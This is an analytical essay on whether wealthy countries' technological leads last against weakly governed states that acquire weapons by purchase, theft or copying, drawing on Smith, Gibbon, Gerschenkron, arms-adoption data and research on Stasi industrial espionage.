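# Whether Wealthy Countries Can Outcompete Weakly Governed States That Buy or Steal Advanced Technology

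## The argument that a technological lead will not last

A technological lead is how far one country is ahead of another in some technology. Analysts measure it by the years the follower would need to reach the leader's present position, or by the difference in what the two countries' machines can do today. Rich countries have often relied on such leads for their safety. In the 1950s the United States used a large nuclear arsenal to offset the Soviet Union's stronger conventional forces in Europe. When it could no longer count on nuclear superiority, it turned to precision-guided weapons backed by better command and communications. As the political scientist Alexander Montgomery (2020) recounts in *Double or Nothing*, rivals' own sensors, computers and long-range missiles then eroded both advantages, and the Pentagon sought a third in fields such as artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous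 systems.

Some people conclude that no technological lead can keep a rich, well-run country safe for long, because rivals that could never have invented a technology can still acquire it. Their argument has the following steps.

1. A state can acquire advanced technology without inventing it.
2. Weak institutions do not prevent a state from acquiring it.
3. Technology acquired in this way gives the state power that it can use.
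4. Therefore a technological lead does not secure the country that holds it.

"Weak institutions" means a government that is poor at carrying out its decisions, or one that neither law nor public opinion checks, or both.

The three claims above are not enough to establish the conclusion, because a state may own a usable weapon and still lose to a country with a better one. The conclusion follows only if rivals also close the gap faster than the leader can reopen it, or if the gap stops mattering once a rival has something that works. The second condition holds for threshold weapons, which give a state most of their value as soon as it has any working version, even an inferior one. Nuclear weapons are the usual example. Evidence about fighter aircraft or factory machinery, where quality matters at every level, may be of little use for judging threshold weapons.

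### Smith and Gibbon on gunpowder

Two eighteenth-century writers held nearly the opposite view. Adam Smith began, in *The Wealth of Nations*, by arguing that wealth invites attack and that the habits that produce it leave people unfit to resist. A herdsman has time to practise with weapons, while an artisan loses income for every hour of drill. In the small farming states of ancient Greece, a fourth or a fifth of the people considered themselves soldiers. People in Smith's day commonly estimated that a European country could keep no more than about one in a hundred under arms without ruining itself. Smith thought a standing army could make up for this, but that a rich nation relying on a part-time militia was always open to conquest by a poorer neighbour, as the Tartars' frequent conquests in Asia had shown.

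Firearms changed this because they were expensive. A musket cost more than a bow and a cannon more than a catapult, and an army could not reuse its powder as it could its javelins. Better artillery also made towns much more expensive to fortify. The advantage therefore passed, in Smith's words, "to an opulent and civilised over a poor and barbarous nation".

Smith's reasoning holds regardless of who invented the gun. A poor nation may own muskets, but it cannot afford enough of them, or the powder and years of drill needed to use them effectively. This protects wealthy nations only while effective weapons stay expensive. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post on military technology and political systems, makes a similar argument about modern weapons. It argues that great-power weapons now cost so much that only states whose people believe in the state can afford a competitive number,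 and that mass-produced smart weapons may end that. One commenter replied that Iran had saturated its neighbours' air defences with cheap drones in the recent war. A forum thread is thin evidence, but the example shows how Smith's reasoning could fail if effective weapons become cheap.

In *Gibbon on the Decline of the Empire in the West*, a reprint of his "General Observations" on Rome's fall, the historian Edward Gibbon argues that the barrier to acquiring advanced technology is a lack of competence more than a lack of money. By his time, war drew on mathematics, chemistry, mechanics and architecture, and he thought mastering these subjects would change a people, so that "before they can conquer, they must cease to be barbarous". His example was Russia, where progress in war had come with matching progress in industry and government. If Gibbon was right, weak institutions do prevent a state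 from acquiring technology, at least when the technology demands this much learning.

But Gibbon's reassurance applied to European civilisation as a whole. He asked his readers to think of Europe as a single republic and to treat the rise or fall of particular kingdoms as a minor matter. A government that fears a particular rival gains little from knowing that the rival will be well administered by the time it wins. The Russian example is also narrower than it looks, because under Peter the Great and his successors Russia gained state capacity, the ability to tax, organise and carry out what a government decides, but remained an autocracy. Smith thought nearly all of Peter's improvements amounted to establishing a standing army, which then carried the sovereign's law into the remotest provinces. By 1756 Russian soldiers seemed no less brave than the Prussians, who were then considered the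 best in Europe. On Smith's reading, a ruler can import the military institution first and then use it to build much of the state.

Gibbon's own account of Rome also includes an example that supports this argument. Constantine and his successors armed and trained barbarian mercenaries, who later helped to ruin the empire without first becoming Romans. Gibbon thought gunpowder would prevent this from happening again, but he warned that new dangers might still come from a people scarcely visible on the map, as the Arab conquests once had.

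Both barriers still appear in recent work. FPRI's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a think tank's summary of a book by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, lists two requirements for adopting a military innovation, which are the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Smith's poor nation lacks the money, and Gibbon's barbarians lack the organisation. An oil-rich state with a badly run army has the money but lacks the organisation, a case neither Smith nor Gibbon had much reason to consider.

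### The advantage of coming late

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron (1962) gave the argument its strongest economic support in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*. He argued that poor countries may develop differently from rich ones, and at a different speed, because they are backward. One reason is that a backward country can buy a machine that works without paying for the failed attempts that came before it. One hypothesis that the economist Albert Fishlow (2003) drew from this work in *Alexander Gerschenkron* is that the more backward an economy is, the more it depends on borrowed advanced technology.

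Besides borrowing technology, latecomers had to find substitutes for things that England had and they lacked. In Germany, large banks supplied the capital. In Russia, which was further behind, the state had to take on more of this role, and in general more backward countries needed more coercive measures to hold down consumption and force saving. This suggests that unaccountable rule need not prevent a country from catching up and may even help its government extract money for investment from the population. Unaccountable rule is much less useful to a government that cannot collect taxes or run a ministry, since such a government cannot substitute for missing banks. Fishlow adds that Gerschenkron's theory gives little attention to the groups competing to control the interventionist state, and that failures of development, which were marginal in Gerschenkron's account, are now more prominent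 than the successes.

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) turn Gerschenkron's idea into a formal model in *Technology and Economic Development*. In the model, weak institutions, poor schooling, bad management and scarce credit all slow the adoption of new techniques. But a country that falls further behind has more to borrow, so it grows faster, and its growth slows as it catches up. In the long run, every country therefore grows at the same rate as the world's technological frontier, and institutions determine how far behind the frontier it settles.

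A simpler model, which follows the work of Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps in the 1960s, makes the arithmetic visible. Let the frontier technology *A* grow at a rate *g* each year, and let the follower's technology *B* grow at the rate *c*(*A* − *B*)/*B*, where *c* stands for how well the follower takes up what others have made. The two growth rates are equal when

*B*/*A* = *c*/(*c* + *g*).

For illustration, if *g* and *c* are both 2 per cent, the follower settles at half the frontier's level, about 35 years behind. If *c* is only 0.5 per cent, it settles at a fifth of the frontier's level, about 80 years behind. If *c* is 2 per cent but the frontier grows at 20 per cent a year, the follower settles at about 9 per cent of the frontier's level but is only 12 years behind. A lead in a fast-moving field can therefore be very large in performance but short in time, and two people who measure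 it differently can disagree about whether it is safe.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that poorer countries made less use of the telegraph in 1900, the telephone in 1950 and the internet in 2000, and they note that the spread of incomes across countries has changed little since the 1950s. They acknowledge that these are correlations. The data also describe whole economies. A dictator can devote the country's best engineers and scarce foreign currency to one weapon, and national averages would not show the result.

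### Four ways to get technology without inventing it

Montgomery identifies four ways a state can get someone else's invention: buying, begging for, stealing or copying it.

Libya bought nuclear technology from the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, whose team ordered casings for Libya's uranium centrifuges from a supplier in Malaysia. The French government helped Israel to build a plutonium programme, and hundreds of French employees worked on the project. Montgomery describes technology acquired this way as "begged". According to one published account, Chinese hackers stole information about the American F-35 fighter. Copying, as Montgomery uses the word, can start from only the knowledge that a thing is possible. After the United States demonstrated its F-117 stealth aircraft in the Gulf War, Russia and China both invested heavily in stealth and in ways to detect it. In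 ordinary speech, copying also includes taking a purchased sample apart, which North Korea does routinely before redesigning the parts so that it can make them at home.

These routes differ in how much tacit knowledge they transfer, meaning the know-how that people learn by practice and that documents leave out. Parts and stolen files carry little of it. Montgomery thinks the best form of transfer is a visit from a varied group of experts who bring the equipment and train their counterparts on it, which a foreign government can arrange but a spy cannot. The recipient also needs absorptive capacity, the skills, industry and organisation that make acquired technology work. Libya, for example, had the money and a supplier but did little more than unpack a few of the parts.

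These examples are good evidence that technology leaks, but much weaker evidence that a badly run state can use what it acquires. Of the recipients, Libya was the clearest case of a state that carried out its plans badly, and it failed most clearly. Israel, China and Russia already had capable scientists and engineers. Montgomery expects newer technologies to leak more easily than centrifuges did, because private companies develop much of the work in AI and advanced communications and keep it largely in digital form, but easier acquisition would not by itself give a state the engineers it lacks.

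### Two meanings of weak institutions

Much of the disagreement about weakly governed states comes from confusing low state capacity with unaccountable rule. A poor democracy may have fair elections and independent courts and still be unable to keep the electricity on. China's rulers face no competitive elections or independent courts, but the state taxes, plans and builds on an enormous scale, so its successes with foreign technology are not evidence about states with low capacity.

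Libya under Muammar Gaddafi was weak in both senses, and the two weaknesses were connected. Montgomery reports that personal mismanagement doomed the country's nuclear programme, and that rulers such as Gaddafi and Argentina's Juan Perón fell for swindlers who promised quick nuclear success, because they lacked scientific expertise or did not trust the scientists they had. Regimes built around one person seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others and to succeed less often. So unaccountable rule can weaken a state's capacity.

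North Korea's government is unaccountable and cannot provide its population with a decent living, yet it built nuclear weapons over roughly 20 to 25 years despite export controls aimed specifically at it. Montgomery argues that North Korea, like China before it, managed to shield the programme from the personal rule that shaped the rest of the state. On this view, a poor and badly run country can still have one capable, protected programme, and that capacity would not show up in a national score for "quality of government".

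Russia is harder to place. Its leaders face few checks, so it is close to the others on accountability. But it has far more capacity than Libya, and it designs advanced weapons that other states want, such as the S-400 air-defence system, which Turkey bought even though it lost access to the F-35 as a result. Russia's capacity is probably lower than China's, because China's industrial base is far larger. All four countries are unaccountable, but what they have done with technology varies enormously. The better guess from these cases alone is that low capacity is a bigger obstacle to making acquired technology work than low accountability.

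### Obtaining, keeping up and winning

People who make this argument also tend to conflate three questions about a weak state: whether it can obtain a technology, whether it can keep up as the technology improves, and whether it can beat the leading country.

Obtaining advanced technology is the easiest step. Libya managed it, at least to the extent that the equipment was delivered. Keeping up takes continual effort because the leader's version keeps changing. Montgomery points out that a rival that copies quickly may still end up years behind with an obsolete model. In the growth models, a weakly governed country can match the leader's pace indefinitely without getting any closer.

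To defeat the technological leader, a military must also build the technology into many of its systems, develop new ways of fighting with it and reorganise itself accordingly. Armed forces resist these changes even in well-run countries. Smith and Gibbon were asking whether poor invaders could conquer rich nations, so a few imported cannon in a Tartar camp would not have changed either's conclusion. People who expect technological leads to fail usually cite technology that states have managed to obtain, so both sides can be right about their evidence while addressing different questions.

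North Korea has not kept up with American weapons technology and could not win a war against the United States. But it has obtained nuclear weapons, and having them is enough to make attacking it far more dangerous. Whether a technological lead protects a country therefore depends a good deal on what the country wants to do with it. A lead large enough to repel an invasion may be useless for forcing a small, hostile state to give way.

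## How fast bought weapons spread, and what they do to the buyer

The political scientist Jacob Gerner Hariri and the economist Asger Mose Wingender, both at the University of Copenhagen, have compiled two centuries of evidence on how often states acquire weapons they did not invent and how long it usually takes them, which cases such as Libya and North Korea cannot establish. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) describes how they worked through about 500 sources, including arms makers' trade registers, old newspaper articles on arms deals and declassified reports on foreign armies.

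### What the arms data record

The data set covers 29 technologies, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone, in seven categories: small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, fighter aircraft, combat helicopters and armed drones. It includes every independent state from 1816 to 2023 except present-day states with fewer than half a million people. Among those excluded states, only Brunei and Malta have armed forces.

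For each state and weapon, Hariri and Wingender looked for the first year the weapon was part of the government's armament. They did not count prototypes or sellers' test specimens. When a state adopted a better weapon in the same category, they marked the older one as superseded, so skipping a step does not make a country look backward. The French army, for example, adopted its first effective breech-loading guns in 1877. The breech-loader counts as superseded in France from 1898, when the army adopted a gun that absorbed its own recoil. For 95.5 per cent of state-weapon pairs, they know either the exact year of adoption or that it fell before or after the study period.

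The 2025 paper counts only conventional weapons for attack, which excludes nuclear weapons and missile defences. It also leaves out warships, because a landlocked country has no use for them. Ballistic missiles are missing because the data were first collected to study how governments repress their own people, and governments rarely fire ballistic missiles at home. The version published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), adds ballistic missiles and tracks 31 technologies in eight categories. The results below come from the 2025 paper, which covers 29.

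The data also leave out quantity and skill, which matter more here. A state with a dozen jet fighters and hardly any trained pilots gets the same mark as one with a thousand fighters and a good air force. Hariri and Wingender reply that armies buy centrally and like to standardise, so once a government adopts a weapon, the new model quickly replaces the old. Tsarist Russia adopted a new magazine rifle in 1891 and within five years had made two million, enough for all its soldiers. The British navy began sheathing the hulls of its larger warships in copper in 1779 and had covered the whole fleet by 1786, when only 3 per cent of British merchant ships had copper.

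Those are good examples of what a state with a working arsenal or dockyard can do, but they are of little use for understanding a government that buys one squadron of aircraft and then cannot pay for the second. The coding also doesn't account for lost capabilities, so a state whose helicopters no longer fly for lack of spare parts still counts as having helicopters. All these gaps make badly run states look better armed than they are.

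### A head start of about five years

The share of states that have a new weapon usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts adopt it. Prussia began issuing breech-loading rifles to its soldiers in 1848, and for years only a few of its allies followed. The rifle let a soldier reload lying down and fire three to five times as fast as with a muzzle-loader. Adoption sped up after Prussia used it to beat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, and by 1870 only a few states lacked breech-loaders.

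Tanks, jet fighters and modern artillery followed the same pattern but did not reach every state within fifty years. Hariri and Wingender attribute this partly to price. Some countries, especially small ones, decided to rely on allies or on their remoteness instead.

The two researchers compare countries by adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's first use anywhere and its first use in a given country. France had recoil-absorbing artillery in 1898 and Germany in 1904, so Germany's lag was six years. Western European states, Russia and the United States have the shortest lags, but even theirs average between five and ten years. Prussia, and then Germany, led for most of the nineteenth century, and the United States for most of the twentieth. A leading power has therefore usually been the first to adopt only some weapons and has adopted many others soon after their first use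 elsewhere.

Hariri and Wingender then used 1,064 cases in which a state adopted a weapon to estimate how much sooner states with certain characteristics did so. They compared states weapon by weapon, so the results do not simply reflect that a tank costs more than a rifle.

| Characteristic of the state | Years sooner, taken alone | Years sooner, alongside the other four | Years sooner, compared with the same state at other times |
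|---|---|---|---|
| At war within ten years of the weapon's introduction | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| A neighbour adopted the weapon within those ten years | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Above-median material capabilities | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.1* |
| Above-median income per person | 6.3 | 4.5 | −0.3* |
| Democracy | 4.5 | 1.3* | −0.2* |

*Estimates from Hariri and Wingender. An asterisk marks a figure that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.*

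States in the richer half of the world adopted weapons about six years sooner than states in the poorer half, or four to five years sooner after controlling for the other characteristics. The last column compares each state with itself at different times. Income and size drop out of that comparison because countries seldom change rank in either, but war and a neighbour's purchases still matter. Hariri and Wingender read this as a sign that fear of a better-armed neighbour drives adoption. That is plausible, although neighbours may also buy at the same time because the same salesman or foreign patron has arrived in the region.

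The five-year figure supports the claim that leads in weapons are short, but a short lead can still be valuable to a country that keeps developing new weapons. How much protection it gives depends on how fast the weapon is changing. The second generation of battle tanks appeared in 1960 and the third in 1980. If a poorer state adopts each generation five years after a richer one, it is a generation behind for only five of those twenty years. The second and third generations of jet fighters appeared in 1954 and 1960, so the same delay would leave it a generation behind for five years out of six.

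The five years also understate how far behind the weakest states are. The regression leaves out every state that never adopted the weapon, so it measures only how late the poorer buyers were. It also compares the top half of the world with the bottom half, and the gap between Britain and Chad is presumably larger than that.

The regression also lacks a measure of state capacity. "Material capabilities" is an index of population, urban population, steel output, energy use, soldiers and military spending, so it mostly captures size and industry. The democracy measure does bear on accountability, but it makes almost no difference once the regression accounts for wealth and geography. Lack of accountability by itself does not seem to have made governments wait longer for weapons. The data do not show whether governments that cannot carry out their decisions waited longer, only that many poor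 states managed to buy weapons.

### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

Research on civilian technology shows why the date a country adopts a technology may be a poor guide to what it gains. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) distinguishes the adoption lag, which is how long after its invention a technology reaches a country, from the intensity of use, which is how much of it the country ends up using. Two countries that both imported their first tractors in 1950 would have the same adoption lag, even if fifty years later one had a tractor on nearly every farm and the other had a few hundred on state farms.

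Over two centuries, poor countries moved closer to rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. Comin (2016), in a summary covering 25 technologies, notes that spindles and steamships took a very long time to reach most countries and much longer to reach non-Western ones, whereas mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within a few years of each other.

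Incomes nevertheless diverged. Comin and Mestieri attribute a significant part of the nineteenth-century divergence to differences in adoption lags, and the twentieth-century divergence to differences in intensity of use. In the growth model in their earlier working paper, changes in lags and intensity together accounted for 80 per cent of the divergence between rich and poor countries since 1820. That figure depends on the model, and the abstract of the published article does not repeat it, but the distinction between lags and intensity holds without it.

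This supports the first step of the argument about technological leads, since almost every technology now reaches almost every country quickly. But it weakens the inference that a country with a technology will gain power from it, because poor countries fell behind in income during the twentieth century even as new machines reached them faster than ever. If weapons followed the same pattern as tractors, the five-year lag would be the least important part of the gap.

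Hariri and Wingender argue that weapons do not spread quite like tractors. Millions of households and firms decide separately whether to buy a tractor or a telephone, and each needs the money and knowledge to use it, whereas a single ministry can buy rifles and order every soldier to carry one. A weakly governed state could therefore do much better with arms than with civilian machinery. The argument is convincing for rifles but less so for a fighter squadron, which needs mechanics, fuel, spare parts and flying hours, and so depends on much of the same economy that failed to make use of the tractors.

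### The coercive imbalance

Hariri and Wingender use the term "coercive imbalance" for when a government's weapons are far more modern than the country it rules. In *The Perils of Modern Arms*, they write that countries centuries behind Western Europe in social and economic terms are often only decades behind in arms. According to Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development*, a summary of their research for general readers, the poorest countries in 2010 had lower incomes per person than the richest countries had in 1820, about 190 years earlier. But on average they had adopted as many arms technologies as the richest countries had in the 1960s, about 50 years earlier.

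In Western Europe, military and industrial technology developed together. Krupp and Vickers made steel before they made guns, and Henry Bessemer developed his cheap steelmaking process because he wanted more durable artillery. A country that could make modern guns therefore also had modern factories, along with the workers and middle classes that came with them. Elsewhere governments bought the guns, and steel artillery reached remote parts of the world long before the Bessemer process did. *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, Hariri and Wingender's post on the Journal of Politics blog, compares each country's lag in arms with its lag in economic development. In every region outside Western Europe, most countries lagged much less in arms. Gerschenkron's "advantage of backwardness" is that latecomers can buy what others have already developed, but Hariri and Wingender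 argue that for arms it became a disadvantage to the population.

"Centuries against decades" probably exaggerates the contrast, because the two gaps are measured differently. An army counts as having adopted a weapon in the first year it has any, while income per person depends on how widely millions of people use thousands of technologies. By Comin and Mestieri's measure of first arrival, the poorest countries are not centuries behind in telephones either. But the imbalance is real, because Hariri and Wingender also compare arms with other technologies directly and report that non-Western countries have generally adopted arms much faster since at least 1850.

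Schmid (2017), however, in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, studied patents held by organisations that serve defence ministries and found no difference between the rates at which military and civilian technologies spread. The two results can both be true, because Hariri and Wingender trace who owns the finished weapon, while patents trace who builds on an invention. A state can buy a helicopter without learning how to design one. If both are right, military hardware has spread unusually fast, but the knowledge behind it has spread no faster than knowledge of civilian technology.

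### Buying the weapons without building the state

People who expect well-governed countries to win in the long run often assume that bad government puts a country at a disadvantage in military competition. Gibbon made a version of this argument when he claimed that barbarians would have to become civilised before they could conquer. European history partly supports this view, and Hariri and Wingender retell the usual account.

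Muskets took little training to use and worked best in volleys, so winning required large armies. These armies needed officials to conscript men, supply them and collect the taxes that paid for them. Taxes were never enough, so rulers also borrowed, and to borrow cheaply they had to give creditors legal rights. They also had to grant representation to the people they taxed and conscripted. Artillery meanwhile destroyed nobles' castles, leaving rulers with fewer rivals at home. On this account, kings had to build a tax administration to survive, and eventually had to share power with the people who paid the taxes.

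A ruler who buys modern weapons can skip much of this. A tank or an aircraft costs far more than a musket, but it destroys more per dollar and per soldier. Scientia reports that a modern assault rifle, though far deadlier, costs the American government only about 2.5 times as much as a flintlock did in the early nineteenth century. A small, loyal and well-equipped force can now do what once took a mass army, so the ruler needs fewer conscripts and less tax, and has less reason to bargain with the people who would supply them.

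Smith expected costly weapons to favour rich nations over poor ones, while George Orwell, whom Hariri and Wingender quote, thought they favoured despots over their own subjects. Both effects can occur at once, since a poor country's ruler may be too weak to fight a rich country but easily strong enough to control the capital.

The two researchers tested the argument on a panel of countries from 1850 to 2010. Countries with a larger coercive imbalance were less democratic, used violent repression more often, and had more corrupt and less competent bureaucracies. Their governments also invested less in censuses and other statistics, which a state needs in order to tax its people.

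If this is right, competition between states does less to remove bad governments than the European story suggests, and a state that buys weapons instead of reforming may be weaker for it later. It can hold down its own population, but it has not built the tax system, schools or competent ministries needed to maintain complicated weapons or fight a long war. The evidence therefore gives less reason to expect armed autocracies to reform under pressure, but it is much less clear that they will be harder to stay ahead of. In the same data, countries with more advanced arms also did better in the wars they started.

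Bought weapons usually remove the pressure to govern well, but there are exceptions. A ruler without oil, minerals or a generous ally has to tax to pay for them. A serious enemy also restores some of the pressure, as Israel's history suggests. The statistical results are averages over many governments that faced no such enemy.

### Weapons and the chances of democracy

Uprisings contributed to about two-thirds of the successful transitions to democracy between 1820 and 2010, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* (2023). Weapons that make uprisings easier to put down should therefore help keep autocrats in office, and Hariri and Wingender's *Jumping the Gun* (2023) finds that they do. Each year, an autocracy with the most advanced arms is about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become a democracy than one with the least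 advanced, which adds up to roughly 13 points over a decade.

In their 2025 paper, Hariri and Wingender divided the world's autocracies each year by whether their arms were more or less advanced than is typical for their income, then looked at what happened after a protest movement began. In the less well-armed group, the chance of democratisation rose by 15 percentage points after one year and stayed higher for several years. In the better-armed group, the effect was small after one year and close to zero after that. Since 1816, autocracies in the less well-armed half have democratised twice as often as those in the better-armed half. Most of that difference arose before the Second World War and after 1989, so the relationship may have been different during the Cold War.

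Modern arms are associated with a lower risk of every kind of regime change except military coups. A dictator who buys them therefore becomes safer from the public, but the army holds the weapons. New equipment makes it easier for officers to seize power, though it may also make them more content and less inclined to try.

None of this proves that the arms caused the outcome. A ruler with a firm grip on power may be better able to buy weapons, in which case that grip would explain both the arsenal and the lack of democracy. To address this, Hariri and Wingender use an instrumental variable, something that affects a country's arms for reasons unconnected with the ruler's strength. Their variable is arms adoption in other countries, with nearby countries given more weight. Weapons spread outwards from where they are invented, and a government does not choose its location. They use this variable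 to predict how well armed a country would be, then test whether the predicted arms, rather than the actual ones, go with less democratisation.

The method works only if other countries' arms affect a country's democracy solely through that country's own arms. But a country surrounded by well-armed states may also trade more, grow richer or fight more wars, and each of these could affect its politics. Hariri and Wingender checked whether their instrument was related to income, trade, interstate wars and military disputes, and concluded that it was not.

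The economists Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) reran the study for the Institute for Replication. Their paper, *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reproduced the main findings from the original data and code. When they gave recent weapons more weight than old ones, the estimates stayed about the same size, but some became less certain. Leaving out one country, one decade or one region at a time changed little, so the result does not depend on a few unusual dictatorships.

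The instrument did less well in its test. Sen and colleagues shuffled its values among the observations 1,000 times and counted how often chance produced a relationship as strong as the real one. This happened once for income, 21 times for interstate wars, and never for trade or military disputes. So the instrument does seem to be related to the things it was supposed to be independent of. They call the support for this part of the method "somewhat less clear" and add that they lacked the computing power for a better test, which would have rebuilt the instrument each time. Their shortcut may be too severe, since shuffling the values breaks up the similarity between neighbouring countries and successive years, and so can understate how often chance would produce a relationship this strong.

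Modern arms are clearly associated with lasting autocracy. Given the pattern after protests, the arms probably cause it, but the size of the effect is uncertain. This finding also concerns accountability more than capacity. The evidence that bought arms make officials less competent comes from the companion study of coercive imbalances, which has the same weakness because it also relies on geography to separate cause from effect.

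### Armed drones

Hariri and Wingender date the armed drone from 1995, when the United States introduced the Predator, and they leave drones out of their lag calculations because they are still spreading. For years the United States sold armed drones sparingly and mainly to close allies, and China and Turkey took much of the business it turned away. Chinese makers sold to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Iraq and Nigeria, among others. Turkey sold its Bayraktar TB2 to Poland and Ukraine, and also to Ethiopia, Mali and Burkina Faso, whose governments were fighting rebels and did not control all their territory. These last three are about as clear a case as one could find of low-capacity states obtaining a recent weapon. They bought it largely to fight enemies at home, as one would expect from the coercive imbalance, and they depend on the seller for munitions and parts.

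Iran's case is unusual because the technology went from a poorer country to a stronger one. The Iranian Shahed-136 is a cheap drone that flies to a set of coordinates and explodes. Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine in the autumn of 2022, then began making them in Tatarstan under the name Geran-2. In one night in September 2025, Ukraine's air force counted 810 attacking drones and decoys. The United States has borrowed the idea too. In December 2025, its Central Command announced that it had stationed a squadron of one-way attack drones in the Middle East. The drones resemble the Shahed and cost about $35,000 each.

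Iran and Russia both have unaccountable governments, but they aren't weak in the way Mali is. Both have engineers and arms factories, which Russia needed to go from buying Shahed drones to launching hundreds a night. The Shahed does show that a government under heavy sanctions, with an air force decades out of date, can design a weapon that much stronger militaries want.

Iran has also armed non-state groups. Burilkov points out in *The democratisation of asymmetry* that Iran-backed militias such as the Houthis in Yemen now have precision-guided missiles, which only powerful militaries used to possess, and that the Houthis disrupted Red Sea trade even though several Western warships were there to stop them. The Houthis made shipowners take the longer route around Africa without having to match those warships.

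When weapons are this cheap, an analyst learns very little from the year a government adopted them. A government with fifty one-way drones and a government that can launch 800 in a night have both adopted the technology, but only the second can exhaust an enemy's air defences. Smith argued that rich countries are protected because poor ones cannot afford enough good weapons. With drones, that protection depends on the price of a drone compared with the price of shooting it down.

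## What a copier gains from stolen designs

A government that buys fighter aircraft usually depends on the seller for engines, munitions and spare parts. To end that dependence it has to make these itself, and if it cannot design them it may try to steal designs. Reports of such thefts are common, but they rarely show what the thief gained. The best evidence comes from East Germany, because its spies kept an index of what they stole, and it survived.

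### Measuring East German espionage

As Western governments tightened restrictions on exports of advanced goods to communist countries, East Germany relied more on spying. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had a department for scientific and technical intelligence with about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988. State firms sent the Stasi lists of what they wanted. In November 1986 the optics maker Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents on a one-megabit memory chip and samples of it, for delivery in 1987. Informants supplied manufacturing information and a sample in 1988.

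Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the Stasi's index to estimate what espionage was worth to East German industry between 1970 and 1989. Their working paper of the same name (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes the method in detail. The index lists 189,725 reports from 2,968 informants. Half of the informants supplied four reports or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344.

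Stasi evaluators labelled each report with keywords such as "Metallurgy", "Optics" or "IBM". Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned those they could to 16 industries. A report counted towards an industry if at least one of its keywords belonged to it. They matched about 152,000 reports to industries, and roughly 100,000 of those concerned computers, office machines and electronics.

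They then asked whether industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with the same industries in West Germany. They compared them by total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If two factories have the same number of workers and the same value of machinery, and one produces twice as much, its total factor productivity is twice as high. Better technology can explain the difference, but so can better management. Glitz and Meyersson calculated its growth as

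growth in productivity = growth in output per worker − ⅓ × growth in capital per worker.

For example, if output per worker rises by 5 per cent and capital per worker by 6 per cent, total factor productivity rises by 3 per cent. The East German government manipulated some of its published statistics, so the two economists used figures that Gerhard Heske reconstructed mainly from confidential internal records.

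For each industry, they counted the reports received over three years per million euros of output and measured how the productivity gap with West Germany changed over the next three years. They adjusted for the size of the existing gap, patent applications on both sides, lasting differences between industries, and anything that affected all industries in the same year. In the working paper, an industry's gap narrowed by about 7 per cent more than it otherwise would have when the industry received 1.4 more reports per million euros of output (one standard deviation).

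This correlation could mislead, because the Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that it already expected to catch up. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only the reports they would expect from informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi had placed before it could know how the next two decades would go. They also used the departure of productive informants, who stopped reporting when they retired, lost their jobs or risked exposure. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the original one. Stasi reports should not have predicted how other countries did against West Germany, and when Glitz and Meyersson tested this for 18 developed countries, only Luxembourg showed even a weak relationship.

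The published estimate is that, without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 version put the effect at about 6 per cent. Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* gives 9.5 per cent and ITIF's *Industrial Espionage Reduced Productivity Gap* (2020) gives 10.3 per cent, each from a different version. These figures do not all measure quite the same thing, but that cannot explain why the published estimate is about twice the 2017 one. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

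East Germany remained far behind West Germany even if the largest estimate of the gains from spying is right. The 2017 paper estimated that West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989. If that estimate and the published effect are both right, two decades of very successful spying raised East German productivity from about 30 per cent of the West German level to about 35 per cent.

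### Which secrets helped, and which industries

In 1980 the Stasi began grading reports for quality. Only 2.8 per cent of graded reports received the highest grade, "very valuable", but these produced most of the benefit. In the 2017 estimates, a top-grade report narrowed the gap more than seventy times as much as an average report. The middling reports, which made up most of the haul, had no detectable effect. Oddly, the lowest-graded reports also seemed to help somewhat, which suggests that either the grades or the estimates are rough. But the published version also broadly supports the conclusion that a few good reports mattered most.

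Espionage was also most useful where East Germany was only slightly behind West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of the existing gap. A given number of reports had about twelve times as much effect in the group with the smallest gaps as in the group with the largest, where the effect was indistinguishable from zero. They argue that this is because engineers near the frontier could understand the stolen information and use it in their own production.

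Gerschenkron argued that backward countries have more to gain from borrowing. Industries that were further behind tended to catch up faster, as his idea implies, but stolen information contributed little to their progress. A state that is far behind may learn more from ordinary machinery and textbooks than from the leader's latest secrets.

Spying also displaced domestic research. Industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents afterwards. In the working paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in spying reduced later applications by about half the East German average. Patents are only a rough measure of research, especially in a planned economy, but the historian Kristie Macrakis reached a similar conclusion using Stasi files. She argued that East Germany came to put its resources into stealing technology and neglected its own innovation. In a news article that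 OODA Loop reposted, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" but not "a strategy to become a world leader".

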